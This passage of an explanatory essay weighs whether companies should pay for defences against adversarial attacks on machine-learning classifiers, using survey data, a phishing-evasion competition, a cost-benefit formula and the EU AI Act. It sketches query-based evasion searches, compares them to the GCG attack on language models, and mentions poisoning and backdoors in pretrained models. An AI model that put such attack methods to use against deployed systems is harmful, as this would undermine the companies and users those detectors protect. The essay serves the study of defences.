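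*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks add high overhead for little return in systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients or easily query it, and they cannot change its input features freely because the features depend on one another. The paper promotes its own alternative, so it may be biased against other defences, but its reasons are specific to network intrusion and plausible there.

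### The case for preparing anyway

An attacker can find a classifier's weak points without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes, keep the one that works best and repeat. This is the same kind of search as the GCG attack on language models, with random guesses in place of the gradient. It may take more attempts than a search that uses gradients, but training the classifier to resist small changes could still help against it.

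Apruzzese and colleagues themselves give the example of a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector. One person working alone did it in 12 days with 608 queries. The contestants could see each detector's score, which real phishers often cannot, so the real task may be harder.

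The number of attackers who could run such a search depends on how many models they can reach. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked how many queries outsiders can make and compared the answers with the number required by 11 published evasion attacks that rely only on queries.

| Queries | Practitioners whose model allows this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
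| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Outsiders could not reach more than a third of the models, while about 29% allowed at least 100 queries. An attacker who also needed access to the model itself would have had it in only 4.1% of cases. Outsiders could directly access the training data in 6.6% of cases, but many companies took some of their data from public sources, where someone could tamper with it first. Nearly half adapted models that others had trained, which could already contain a backdoor.

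These figures show that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do, so a company may be right to reject a defence built for an attacker who knows everything. But a large minority of companies could not justify rejecting one on those grounds. The answers cover only the access practitioners know about, so the real exposure may be greater.

The shortage of known incidents is similarly hard to interpret. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of over 1,600 reported AI failures and found only a handful under "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning". But Grosse and colleagues found in 2022 that evasion and poisoning do occur in practice, and Mink and colleagues cite an attack that fooled the face recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. If hardly anyone monitors models for attacks, many incidents will go unnoticed. However, *You Don't Need Robust Machine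 Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* points out that academics with no harmful intent carried out some of the supposed real-world attacks, and that others would not have served a real attacker's aims.

### When declining a defence makes sense

According to Grosse and colleagues' 2023 paper, a company will pay for a defence only if it costs less than the expected damage from the attack. A defence rarely removes all of that damage, so the comparison should be with the part it prevents:

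$$C < (p_0-p_1)\,L.$$

Here $C$ is the yearly cost of the defence, including staff time and lost accuracy. $L$ is the loss from a successful attack, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the yearly chances of a successful attack without and with the defence. Suppose an attack would cost a company \$1 million and the defence lowers its chance from 10% to 4% a year. The defence is then worth \$60,000 a year, which is less than the \$150,000 needed to pay one specialist. If the attack would cost \$5 million, the defence is worth \$300,000 a year, enough to justify hiring the specialist.

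Apruzzese and colleagues focus mainly on $p_1$. If attackers blur logos and the defence only stops small changes to pixels, $p_1$ is almost the same as $p_0$ and even a free defence is worth little. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, argued similarly in a public discussion that they quote. He asked "why prioritize this one?" when many attacks that were more common already got past detection.

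He had considered the threat and ranked it below others. Most of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had not considered it, and the participant who misunderstood how attackers use queries would have put $p_0$ close to zero. Their companies may still have made the right choice, but nobody there had done the calculation. More information could lead such a company to adopt a defence. Sophos would need a cheaper or more effective defence, or a change in what attackers do.

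### Toolkits that practitioners had not heard of

Free software already removes some of the work. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed three toolkits that developers can use to attack a model and test how well it resists: CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit and secml, which several of Sec-SVM's inventors helped to write. TensorFlow, one of the main libraries for building models, already linked to similar testing tools. Three years later, none of the participants in the study by Mink and colleagues knew of any such tools.

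Siva Kumar and colleagues report that some security analysts assumed the main libraries were already secure against such attacks. A developer who believes this has no reason to look for an extra toolkit.

Mink and colleagues recommend building defences into the libraries and cloud services that people already use, as several participants had suggested. They also advise companies to begin with lightweight monitoring, which records suspicious use without changing the model and so has little or no effect on accuracy. The records would give managers some evidence about $p_0$ before they pay for anything more. Companies would still have to decide what an attacker is likely to change, and built-in defences would not make a bank more willing to accept extra errors.

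### A legal duty of robustness

A law could create the requirement that practitioners say they lack. Some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed took security courses only because clients or government agencies demanded them. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues found that outsiders' access to models and data was unrelated to how much practitioners knew about security. They concluded that better knowledge would not be enough and that regulation was needed.

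Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, and lists poisoning and evasion among the threats. Many of the systems in the interviews, such as sales forecasts, would probably not count as high-risk. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until then, companies have less legal reason to pay for a defence.

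The Act requires measures against these attacks only "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider this phrase crucial because not every attack is possible against every system. A company whose model accepts no outside queries could reasonably argue that it does not need to defend against attacks that depend on them. A company that lets anyone query its model would find that harder to argue, and would have to find out what a defence costs.
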